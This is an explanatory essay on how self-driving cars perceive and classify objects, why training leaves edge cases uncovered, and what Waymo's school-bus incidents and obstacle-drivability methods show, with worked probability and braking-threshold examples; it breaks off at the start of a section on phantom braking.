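# Edge cases in machine perception, and why trained systems miss the concept their designers intend

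## How a self-driving car learns to recognise what is on the road

A self-driving car depends on machine perception, which turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a usable description of the surroundings. Most of the software that does this today is trained. Engineers collect many examples and run a procedure that adjusts a program until its outputs fit them, rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. This works well on ordinary traffic but less well on edge cases, which are inputs or situations that are rare or absent in the training data and that the car must still handle.

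Melanie Mitchell, a professor of computer science at Portland State University, gave a widely reprinted example in her Aeon essay *How do you teach a car that a snowman won't walk across the road?* (2019), which Mind Matters' *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (2019) quotes. A driver rounds a bend and finds something in the road. The driver goes over a torn paper bag, a lost shoe or a tumbleweed, but swerves around broken glass. Most people stop for a dog but keep going if they see a flock of pigeons, because the birds will fly off. People make these distinctions quickly, usually without noticing. A self-driving car has to make the same distinctions using its sensors, code and training examples.

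### From sensor readings to a path

Suppose a paper bag lies in the road 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car will reach it in a little over four seconds.

The cameras supply pictures, which the software receives as grids of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives six to eight cameras as typical. A picture records the bag's colour and creases, but distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes. Light makes the 120-metre round trip to the bag in about 400 nanoseconds. Each echo becomes a point in space, and a small bag at that range may yield only a handful of points, enough to show where it is and how low it lies. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and the change in the echo's frequency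 gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Dry paper reflects radio waves weakly, so radar may barely register the bag.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same division of work, with lidar for shape, cameras for signs and colours, and radar for speed and for conditions such as fog and heavy rain that obscure a camera's view. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an interest in arguing for several kinds of sensor, since its rival Tesla relies on cameras. But a single picture can mislead. Waymo's Daniel Rosenband opened a talk at the Hot Chips conference with a photograph of what looks like a red balloon in front of a traffic light, where software can mistake it for a red signal. According to ASCII.jp (2026), Google's general-purpose model Gemini apparently still could not distinguish between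 the two.

The car's software has to use an object's colour, shape, position and motion to infer whether hitting it would do harm, because no sensor on the car measures that.

In the older, modular design, separate programs carry out the inference in sequence. Detection draws a box around the pixels and points that belong to the bag. Classification then assigns a label from the label set, a fixed list of categories that the designers chose in advance, such as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, animal and debris. A tracking program links the box to those from the previous few frames to estimate speed and direction, which distinguishes a bag lying still from one blowing across the lane. Prediction uses both the track and the label to extend the object's path a few seconds into the future. The label matters because a stationary pedestrian may start walking, unlike a bollard. The planner then compares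 candidate paths (straight over, brake, steer around), adds up penalties for things like collision, harsh braking and leaving the lane, and picks the path with the lowest total. A controller converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The planner receives the bag only as a box with a label and a velocity. If the label is "debris", the planner cannot distinguish the bag from a brick of the same size unless an engineer has also included information about material or weight. A high penalty for hitting debris makes the car brake for litter, while a low one lets it drive over bricks. Hu and colleagues list this among the standing defects of the modular design, in which hand-built interfaces fail in unusual scenes and early mistakes grow as later stages build on them. The design does let engineers inspect each stage, so when the car brakes for the bag, they can check the box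 and the label to find out which stage went wrong.

### One network or several

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a neural network that engineers train as a whole. A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes in sensor data and outputs either control settings or a path, which is usually a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds.

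Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, said in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the company's driving network takes in raw video and outputs the next action, with no explicit step for perceiving vehicles or road edges. He said thirty seconds of input can come to about two billion tokens (the small pieces into which a network divides its input), which the network must reduce to roughly two, one for steering and one for acceleration. Engineers can still prompt the same network for a three-dimensional map or an explanation in words to help them find faults, but only the control outputs move the car.

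Elluswamy's reason for dropping the modular design was that nobody could write down the necessary judgements. His example is a puddle on a two-way road. The car ought to go round it through the oncoming lane if that lane is empty, but a planner with hand-written costs has a heavy penalty for entering that lane, and no engineer knows how to weigh that penalty against a splash. He also showed a Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross, and another reversing and driving around some geese that had settled on the road. These cases are close to Mitchell's pigeons, and they show that a trained system can make such distinctions. However, the company picked the clips, so they do not show how often the car gets such cases right.

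Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, has argued for a single network since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combining a rules-based system with a learned one often gives the worst of both.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, once used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes the system that replaced them. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, along with lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, runs alongside it for scenes that need more interpretation. Both feed a decoder that predicts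 what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate validation layer checks the path against constraints including physical limits and traffic law, and provides a fallback if the path fails.

That sounds like the modular chain again, but the engineers train the parts together. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not its architecture, in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The same article points out that Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly single network contains a "safety expert sub-system", and concludes that both camps exaggerate the gap between them. This seems right. The chip company NVIDIA sells both designs together, with a conventional perception and planning system running alongside an end-to-end one. Each system generates a path,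 and an arbitration layer picks between them in real time, Nikkei Business (2026) reported from an industry summit in September.

There is still dispute over whether a learned driving system needs an independent check and sensors besides cameras. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt favour the company with the longest record, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the dispute.

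In a modular car, the label set and the planner's cost function show part of how the designers intend the car to treat a paper bag, while in an end-to-end car that intention is implicit in the driving that the engineers chose as training data. Both kinds of car learn to map sensor readings to outputs by fitting examples.

### What training does

The basic method is supervised training, which uses examples that pair an input with the output the engineers want, called the label. For a classifier, the input might be a picture and the label "animal". For an end-to-end system, they might be several seconds of video and the path a human driver took. In 2019, Mitchell described collections that people had labelled by hand. Machines have since taken over much of this work. Waymo now uses automatic labelling software on the driving data it collects, and trains the small models that fit in a car to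 reproduce the outputs of much larger ones.

Suppose a classifier with four labels receives a picture of a dog. Its last step converts four raw scores, one per label, into positive numbers that add up to one, which engineers read as probabilities.

| Label | Network's output | Correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Pedestrian | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Cyclist | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
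| Animal | 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 |

A loss function turns this into a single measure of error. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

loss = −ln(0.60) ≈ 0.51

The loss would have been about 0.01 if the network had given "animal" a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it had given "animal" a probability of 0.01. The loss is therefore much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones.

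The training program next works out, for every weight in the network, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Engineers call these slopes gradients. For cross-entropy, the last column of the table gives the slope for each of the four raw scores, so the score for "animal" should rise and the other three should fall, with "pedestrian" falling the most. The program passes these slopes backwards through the network, layer by layer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. If this changed each score by the amount in the table, the probability of "animal" would rise from 0.60 to about 0.73 and the loss would fall from 0.51 to about 0.32.

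It then repeats this with other examples, millions of times. The training objective, which it tries to reduce, is the average loss over all the examples. In an end-to-end system, the loss might instead be the squared distance between the path the network proposed and the path the driver took. Training then calculates the slopes backwards from the controls to the sensor inputs, as Elluswamy describes in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

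The training calculation uses only the system's outputs, the labels, and how often each kind of example appears. The designers may want the car to distinguish things that are dangerous to hit from things that are not, but this goal affects the weights only through the labels and the choice of examples.

### What a test score covers

A network with enough weights can reach a very low training loss by effectively memorising the answers. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and measure performance on those. They have to split driving data by journey rather than by frame, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. If one were in the training data and the other in the test set, the network could label the test frame correctly from memory.

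The test score supports conclusions about future driving only if we assume that the training cases, the test cases and the cases on the road are all independent draws from the same distribution. The distribution describes which inputs and labels occur together and how often, including how many pedestrians appear at dusk, how many lorries in rain, and how many bags. Under that assumption, if a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand.

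Test accuracy is an average over the distribution, so it can hide a total failure on anything rare. Suppose an object appears in one picture in a million. A random test set of 100,000 pictures has about a one in ten chance of containing it. A classifier that always gets this object wrong loses only one ten-thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy, which no one would notice. Yet a fleet can encounter such rare events often, and Waymo's engineers report that their cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week.

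Even the average score stops being informative when a new city, a new kind of scooter or a first snowfall changes the distribution of what the car sees, because the score was measured under earlier conditions.

Elluswamy said that evaluation was the hardest of the three problems he discussed, and that a random sample of fleet data is mostly "boring highway driving". Tesla instead assembles a balanced test set that deliberately over-represents unusual situations. This is a clear improvement, but the score on such a set no longer estimates the error rate on the road unless someone weights each kind of case by its true frequency. Nobody knows that frequency well for the rarest kinds. The set also cannot include a kind of case that nobody has recorded or imagined. Kendall, who is optimistic about learned driving, acknowledges that the training data will never contain every experience.

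So a car can pass its tests and still meet something on an ordinary street that those tests didn't cover. What does a trained system do with such an input? And why can the rule it learned differ from the concept its designers intended, even when it had plenty of examples?

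## What counts as an edge case

Situations that a car's tests did not cover are often edge cases, which many research papers call corner cases. People in the industry disagree about what "edge case" means. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that edge cases are odd situations that a driver is unlikely to meet in regular driving but still has to manage safely. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, applies the term to anything that a system's training data contain too little of, even if it is common on the road. He complains that companies use the term to excuse embarrassing news stories.

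### Rare, new, hard to perceive or dangerous

The phrase runs together four properties, and an event can have any one of them without the other three.

A hot-air balloon high above a road is rare, but it is easy to see, poses no danger to the car, and is not new to a system that engineers have already trained on a few hundred clips of balloons. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset, published by Waymo, of uncommon scenes that occur with a frequency below 0.03 per cent.

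Now suppose a city replaces all its litter bins with an unusual design. The bins are new to the system, but the car passes hundreds of them a week, and they stand in plain view on the pavement, where they endanger nobody.

An object is not an edge case just because it is hard to perceive or dangerous. A wet paper bag on a dark road is hard to perceive, but litter is common on roads and in the training data, and hitting it does no harm. An oncoming lorry on a two-lane road is dangerous, but cars meet lorries every day and detect them easily.

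More training data would help with the bins, and a better sensor would help with the bag. Neither would help much with the lorry, where the car mainly has to stay in its lane and leave itself room.

Real cases usually combine several of the four. Koopman's team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. This was a dangerous edge case, and it existed only because of the gap in the data, since people in yellow are common on real roads.

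### Sorting cases by level

Researchers first tried to classify edge cases by where the oddity lies. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) summarises the resulting taxonomy, which has five levels.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values outside the expected range, in a few pixels or in many | Low sun that whites out most of the picture |
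| Domain | The look of the whole scene, but not what is in it | Fog, or an unfamiliar town |
| Object | A kind of object that was absent in training | An unfamiliar animal |
| Scene | Known objects in an unusual place or number | A tree lying across the lane |
| Scenario | A pattern that unfolds over time | A car reversing along a motorway |

The scenario level is divided into three types. A novel scenario did not appear in training but poses no extra danger. An anomalous scenario also did not appear in training, and it could well end in a collision. A risky scenario did appear in training but is still dangerous.

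An accident in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 fits the description of a risky scenario. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the danger came from the SUV that hid her, and training the car on more pictures of children would not have helped, because it had no difficulty recognising a child.

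The taxonomy puts novelty, poor visibility and danger into one list. Schmidt and colleagues also object that its examples come from situations people find difficult and ignore what a system's training data contain. One version of the taxonomy classes a traffic jam as an anomaly because it is a collection of known objects in unusual numbers. But BMW and Daimler have sold systems that, according to Schmidt and colleagues, drive themselves only in traffic jams, so a jam is routine for those systems and an empty road would be an anomaly.

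### A definition by probability

Schmidt and colleagues instead define a corner case by its probability under the training data. Write x for what the sensor records, y for the correct label, and P for the distribution of the training examples. A new observation is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

In words, the training data contain practically nothing like this input with this label. The definition has two main kinds. In a semantic corner case, something unfamiliar appears in an otherwise familiar scene:

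P(y) ≈ 0, P(part of x) ≈ 0, P(x) > 0

In a covariate corner case, the whole input looks different but the things in it are familiar:

P(x) ≈ 0, P(y) > 0

One example uses Cityscapes, a dataset of street images with no bad weather and no aeroplanes. For a network trained only on Cityscapes, an aeroplane on the road is a semantic corner case, while a foggy street full of ordinary cars is a covariate one.

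The formulas have two problems if P(x) is read literally as the probability of a picture. A camera practically never produces the same picture twice, so counting exact matches gives every new frame a probability of zero. The semantic formula also seems to require a picture to be more probable than one of its parts, which is impossible. Both problems go away if P(x) measures how closely the general look of a picture resembles the training pictures. Schmidt and colleagues do something like this in their detector. One branch searches for odd regions within the picture, and another can score the whole picture by its distance from the nearest training examples, using the network's internal numbers. But someone has to choose the network, the distance measure and the cut-off, and different choices can change which cases count as edge cases.

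A low-probability case can also be moderate, such as Koopman's example of a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. If the training data cover only dry days and wet days, the system may arbitrarily treat the damp road as dry or wet.

Another of his examples is neither semantic nor covariate. A person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Suppose the data contain many pictures like this, but only with fixed poles, and that the correct answer for the worker, "stay stopped", is common in other scenes. Then P(x) and P(y) are both well above zero, and only the pairing is new. The main definition still covers this case because P(x, y) is near zero.

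The traffic jam, however, is classified correctly. It is a corner case for a system trained on empty country roads but an ordinary case for one trained in jams. Whether a street contains an edge case can therefore depend on which company's car is driving there.

Schmidt and colleagues also accept that a case stops being a corner case once engineers add it to the training data. If they add pictures of kangaroos, the kangaroo is no longer a corner case, even if the car still fails to brake for one. The definition depends only on what the data cover, regardless of how well the system performs or how dangerous the case is, so the new litter bins qualify. Schmidt and colleagues put hidden hazards, such as the child behind the SUV, in a separate class and leave them to future work.

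### How rare events add up

Events can be missing from the training data because the engineers collected it in conditions that exclude them, for instance by driving only on sunny days. A few weeks of driving in a rainy city will fix that. Events can also be missing because the engineers didn't drive far enough, even if they drove in all the right places. This is harder to fix if there are very many kinds of rare event.

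Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of edge case, and each occurs on average once per 10 million miles. Any one kind is negligible, but together they occur on average once per 1,000 miles.

After a fleet has driven 10 million miles, each of the 10,000 kinds has turned up once on average, but by chance some have turned up two or three times and others not at all. The probability that a given kind has not turned up is e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so about 3,680 kinds are still unseen. Together they occur 3,680 times per 10 million miles, so the fleet meets a new kind about every 2,700 miles. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At that pace a fleet would cover the 10 million miles in five weeks and meet roughly 670 more new kinds in the sixth.

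In practice nobody knows how many kinds there are. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets round this by using only the record of what has happened. It divides the number of events whose kind has appeared exactly once by the number of all events, and the result estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. In the example, the fleet has recorded about 10,000 events. The probability that a kind has appeared exactly once is also e⁻¹, so about 3,680 of those events are the only one of their kind:

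3,680 / 10,000 ≈ 0.37

This recovers the 37 per cent without using the total number of kinds. (The chance that the next event is new equals the share of kinds still unseen only because all the kinds here are equally common.)

A company could run this calculation on its own logs, but it would first have to decide which events are of the same kind. Koopman once slowed down for a dog in the middle of the road with a person standing at the side. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that Koopman could not see. An engineer might log this as "dog in road", which the fleet has encountered thousands of times, or as "leash across road", which it may never have encountered. Finer categories produce more events that appear only once, which raises the estimate.

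### Koopman's heavy tail

With 10,000 equally rare kinds of event, the fleet eventually runs out of new ones to meet. After 100 million miles, it meets a new kind only about once every 22 million miles. Koopman expects real roads to be much worse because their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of rare events that are each too unlikely to appear in the training data but together pose too large a risk to ignore.

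The result differs if we add 100,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles and a million kinds that each occur once per billion miles. Each group contributes one event per 1,000 miles, as the original 10,000 kinds do. After 10 million miles, the fleet encounters a new kind about every 440 miles. After 100 million miles, it still encounters one about every 790 miles, so ten times as much driving reduces the rate by less than half.

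Koopman compares this to studying the Powerball lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize, since the odds of winning one are about 1 in 292 million, yet people care most about the grand prize. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important. His figures imply roughly one death per 100 million miles of driving. If one kind of event occurred once every 10 million miles and killed someone half the time, it alone would cause about five times as many deaths. He concludes that companies probably will not solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future, and that even an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away".

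For this argument, Koopman has to assume that the tail is heavy. He gives good reasons to expect this, especially the many ways ordinary things can combine, but he does not fit a distribution to driving records in the essay. He also has to assume that enough of the rare events are dangerous, since a long tail of events like hot-air balloon sightings would do no harm.

The most disputable assumption is that a system usually mishandles what it has not seen. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, agrees in Tech Brew that nobody can collect all the cases, but points out that a sixteen-year-old just out of driving school copes with new situations by reasoning about them. He thinks a car that could reason would need far less data. If the car in the heavy-tailed example handled 99 out of 100 new kinds of situation safely, perhaps by slowing down for anything strange,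 it would fail every 44,000 miles instead of every 440. Koopman accepts that people cope with new situations but doubts that machine learning does, and his conclusion depends on that doubt as much as on the heavy tail.

### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the incident an "edge case" for a robotaxi, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

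If "edge case" means a rare situation, something that happens every school day is not one. Tech Brew gives Waymo's trouble with school buses as an example of something too common to qualify. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars safely deal with thousands of school-bus encounters a week, in a statement that appears in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

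Under Koopman's usage, a common thing can be an edge case if it is scarce in the training data. But he also holds that any mistake by a self-driving car, equipment defects aside, shows that it had too little training on something. Every such failure is then an edge case by definition, so calling it one doesn't explain why it happened.

Mawakana's claim is more plausible if she meant the particular situation in Atlanta, where the car arrived from a side street at the front corner of the bus. That may well be rare. However, it does not account for the 19 cases that the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported between the start of the school year and early December, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one of those cases, a student was still crossing the road.

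In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), does not mention rarity. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off to clear the path because its software determined that it was in the way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and had installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

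School buses did not become rarer after the August release. According to this account, the car detected the bus and yielded to it, then prioritized the wrong consideration. The new prediction method may have had too few examples of stopped buses to learn from, but Waymo does not claim this.

Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, rejects the explanation as incomplete because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed. Blad adds to the doubt by reporting that Atlanta schools counted nine violations in a period that began in May 2025, well before the August release.

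Waymo's main defence is that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Peña made this claim and noted that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 for human drivers. His comparison is unfair to Waymo, since a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. Violations per stopped bus would be the useful figure, but neither of them gives it. Koopman has a stronger argument about repeat violations. Austin officials said that about 98 per cent of drivers ticketed in the autumn did not receive a second ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept committing the same offence.

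Waymo's vehicles continued to fail to stop for school buses after the fix. In December, the company met the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Testimony to the Oregon Legislature quotes an official who lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test and then saw "another two or three violations". If corner cases are defined by probability, those buses stopped being corner cases as soon as the recordings entered the training data.

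This is weaker evidence against retraining than it looks, because at least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

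On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus without a camera may never get a citation.

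## What makes an object an obstacle

An obstacle is something on or near the road that a car should slow for, stop for or steer around. Whether an object is an obstacle depends on the car and the situation as well as the object itself. For example, a car must stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing, but may drive past the same bus once the lights go off, even though its size and weight have not changed.

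A lorry with 25 centimetres of ground clearance can pass over a 12-centimetre-high rock that lies between its wheels, but a sports car with 10 centimetres of clearance will hit it. If the rock lies in line with a wheel, both drivers should avoid it, though a tyre that would burst on it at 100 km/h may roll over it undamaged at walking pace.

Whether an object is an obstacle also depends on its own properties, but no single property is enough to decide it. Bringing a 5-gram plastic bag up to the speed of a car travelling at 108 km/h takes about 2 joules, while a 5-kilogram rock takes about 2,250 joules. Five kilograms of loose snow take as much energy as the rock, but the snow crumbles and spreads the force across the bumper. A shard of glass may weigh no more than the bag and still puncture a tyre.

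The right response also depends on what else the driver could do. Broken glass is worth steering around on an empty road. If a motorcycle is overtaking in the next lane, the driver should slow down and risk the puncture, because swerving could kill someone.

### Five things in the road

Cameras, lidar and radar detect only some of these properties. The table lists what each would typically pick up from a few tens of metres away. A good sensor in good conditions may do better.

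| Object | Camera | Lidar | Radar | What the sensors leave out | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | Colour, creases, fluttering | A few points, fewer if the plastic is clear | Almost nothing | Whether anything is inside | Drive over it if it is empty |
| Rock | A grey patch, easily lost against asphalt | A compact cluster of points with a measurable height | A weak echo, hard to separate from the road's | Weight, and whether it is loose | Steer round it or stop, or straddle it if it is low enough |
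| Bird | A small shape, recognisable close up | A few points that shift as it moves | Very little | Whether it can and will fly off | Ease off to give it time, and brake if it stays and traffic allows |
| Broken glass | Glints that come and go with the light | Few or no points above the road | Almost nothing | How sharp it is | Steer round it if there is room, otherwise slow down and drive through |
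| Standing water | Reflections of the sky, or a dark patch | Gaps, or false points where the surface acts as a mirror | Little from a smooth surface | Depth, current, and the state of the road underneath | Drive slowly through a puddle, but stop if the water could be deep |

If a bag appears in the camera image and the lidar points but returns no radar echo, it is probably not metal. This is only partly reassuring, because a dry wooden block can produce much the same readings and would do far more damage. Lidar measures size well, but size is a poor guide to harm. An inflated bag can be larger than a dangerous rock, and glass on the road may be no higher than the texture of the surface.

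With the bird, the car also has to predict whether it will move. The drivers Mitchell describes keep going because pigeons usually fly off. A pigeon with a broken wing looks much the same from 60 metres away but will still be there when the car arrives. Slowing down a little barely delays the car and leaves time to brake if the bird stays put.

### Three definitions

Engineers need a test that software can apply. The simplest is to treat as an obstacle anything that sticks up from the road by more than, say, 10 centimetres. Lidar measures height directly, so the test needs no labelled examples, and it works on objects nobody anticipated. But it makes the car brake for an inflated plastic bag and ignore a flood. It can also miss things that hang from above. One night in April 2026, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove at 32 mph into a downed utility line hanging across the road, according to Platform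 Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the crash data that companies must file with the regulator.

Alternatively, the software can look up the object's category in a list. A category helps with prediction, but even a correct label can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the list says plastic bags can be driven over, and a builder's van drops a plastic bag containing 25 kilograms of wet sand. The engineers could split the category into full and empty bags, but the only reason to do so is that full bags do damage. So the list already depends on a third definition, that an obstacle is anything that would cause harm if hit.

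This gives the right answer for both bags and the glass, and also for the flood if "impact" includes driving into water. It fails for a football that rolls out between two parked cars. Hitting the ball would do no harm, but a child may be running after it. It also doesn't cover a lane that roadworkers have closed but that is still empty. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, attributes Waymo's November 2026 recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles partly to robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes.

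We can repair the third definition by comparing the expected harm of carrying on with the expected harm of slowing, stopping or steering. Carrying on towards the football risks hitting the child, so the car should slow down. The comparison also explains why the driver beside the motorcycle should not swerve. It is close to what a planner does when it adds up penalties, and it depends on accurate estimates of harm.

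### Waymo's test for what a car can drive over

*Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, a Waymo patent application by Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018), turns the third definition into a procedure. It defines an object as drivable if the car can drive over it without being damaged. Ferguson and colleagues wanted to stop self-driving cars from braking abruptly or changing lanes for things like plastic bags, since a sudden stop can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. The application does not establish that Waymo's cars ever worked this way.

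The software first sets aside anything already on its map and anything far from the car's path. It also sets aside vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, which the car should never drive over. If an object is jagged or about as high as the bumper, the software labels it not drivable and doesn't analyze it further. A trained classifier then scores the remaining objects for four classes: drivable, drivable if the car straddles it, not drivable, and not drivable but likely to move away.

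Each class has its own threshold. In the application's example, the car drives over an object only if the score for "drivable" exceeds 0.9, and straddles one only if the score for that exceeds 0.8. It assumes an animal will move away only if the score for that exceeds 0.9. If a squirrel scores 0.8 for moving away, the car assumes it will stay where it is, and stops or goes round it.

Ferguson and colleagues class a squirrel as not drivable, although it would hardly damage a car and so should be drivable by the stated definition. They evidently care about more than damage to the vehicle, but they did not include this in the definition.

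The labels are a bigger problem. The classifier learns from recorded encounters, and the application proposes labelling each one according to what the vehicle did. The object is labelled "drivable" if the vehicle drove over it and "not drivable" if the vehicle slowed down or went round it. A fleet can collect these labels automatically, and they will usually be right if most drivers judge well.

Labels based on what drivers did can differ from the intended concept, which is harm. A driver who fails to see broken glass at night drives over it, and the glass gets the label "drivable", although the tyre may go flat a mile later, too late for the recording car to capture it. A driver who mistakes an empty bag for a rock swerves, and the bag gets the label "not drivable". More recordings would average out occasional lapses of attention, but they would not correct the labels for glass if most drivers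 fail to see it.

### How sure the car has to be

Suppose the classifier works well and gives an accurate probability p that the thing ahead is a real hazard. The car still needs a rule for when to brake. Write C_miss for the cost of hitting a real hazard and C_false for the cost of braking when there is none. If the car carries on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, assuming that braking for a real hazard prevents all of the harm and has no cost of its own. The car should therefore brake when

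(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If needless braking does 5 units of harm on average, counting discomfort and a small chance of a rear-end collision, and hitting a real hazard does 1,000, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5 per cent. It should therefore brake for an object that is 99 per cent likely to be harmless, even though 99 out of 100 such brakings will be needless.

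The threshold depends on the situation. If a lorry is following closely and the harm from needless braking rises to 50, the threshold rises to about 4.8 per cent. If the car is already so close to the object that braking would prevent only half the harm from a collision, the threshold roughly doubles from 0.5 to 1 per cent. An object with a 2 per cent chance of being a rock is worth braking for on an empty road, but not with the lorry close behind.

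Given these figures, the 0.9 threshold in the patent application looks careless. If the score is a true probability, the car will drive over things that have up to a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. That makes sense only if hitting a hazard is at most nine times as bad as braking for nothing, which might be true of a scraped bumper at low speed but surely not of a brick on a motorway. Ferguson and colleagues present the number only as an example. They also suggest replacing the fixed threshold with a function that sets how sharply the car slows, based on the score, the speed limit and the distance to the vehicle behind.

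Suppose that once every 500 miles of motorway, a car meets a crumpled white object that its software cannot identify more precisely. Out of every hundred such objects, 99 are empty bags and one is a lump of concrete. The probability p that the object is concrete is therefore 1 per cent, which is above the threshold for braking, so the car brakes for all of them and does so needlessly about once every 500 miles.

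Suppose a lorry then sheds a load of empty bags, leaving ten on each mile of road. If the classifier scores each object by its appearance alone, p stays at 1 per cent and the car brakes for every bag. At 60 mph it would meet one every six seconds, so it would brake needlessly about 5,000 times as often as before.

However, the car still meets only one lump of concrete per 50,000 miles. At ten bags to the mile, it would pass 500,000 bags over that distance, so the true value of p on this stretch is about 0.0002 per cent. That is far below the threshold, and the car should carry on. The braking rule was fine, but the classifier's estimate of p was wrong because it had learned from a different mixture of bags and concrete. A human driver would probably work out what had happened after the second or third bag. If the lorry was carrying rubble in bags, though, the same reasoning would raise p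 for every bag.

An engineer could stop the braking by raising the threshold to 2 per cent, but the car would then also drive into the concrete, on any road, because its software cannot distinguish the two. Uber tried to limit false alarms in its test cars by briefly suppressing hard braking, which has the same drawback. Improving the estimate is better. For example, the car could slow gently from far away and look again, since lidar gets roughly four times as many points from the same object at half the distance.

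### Braking for nothing

Drivers call needless automatic braking "phantom braking". NHTSA has investigated it in Tesla, Honda and Daimler vehicles with driver-assistance systems that leave a person responsible for the driving.

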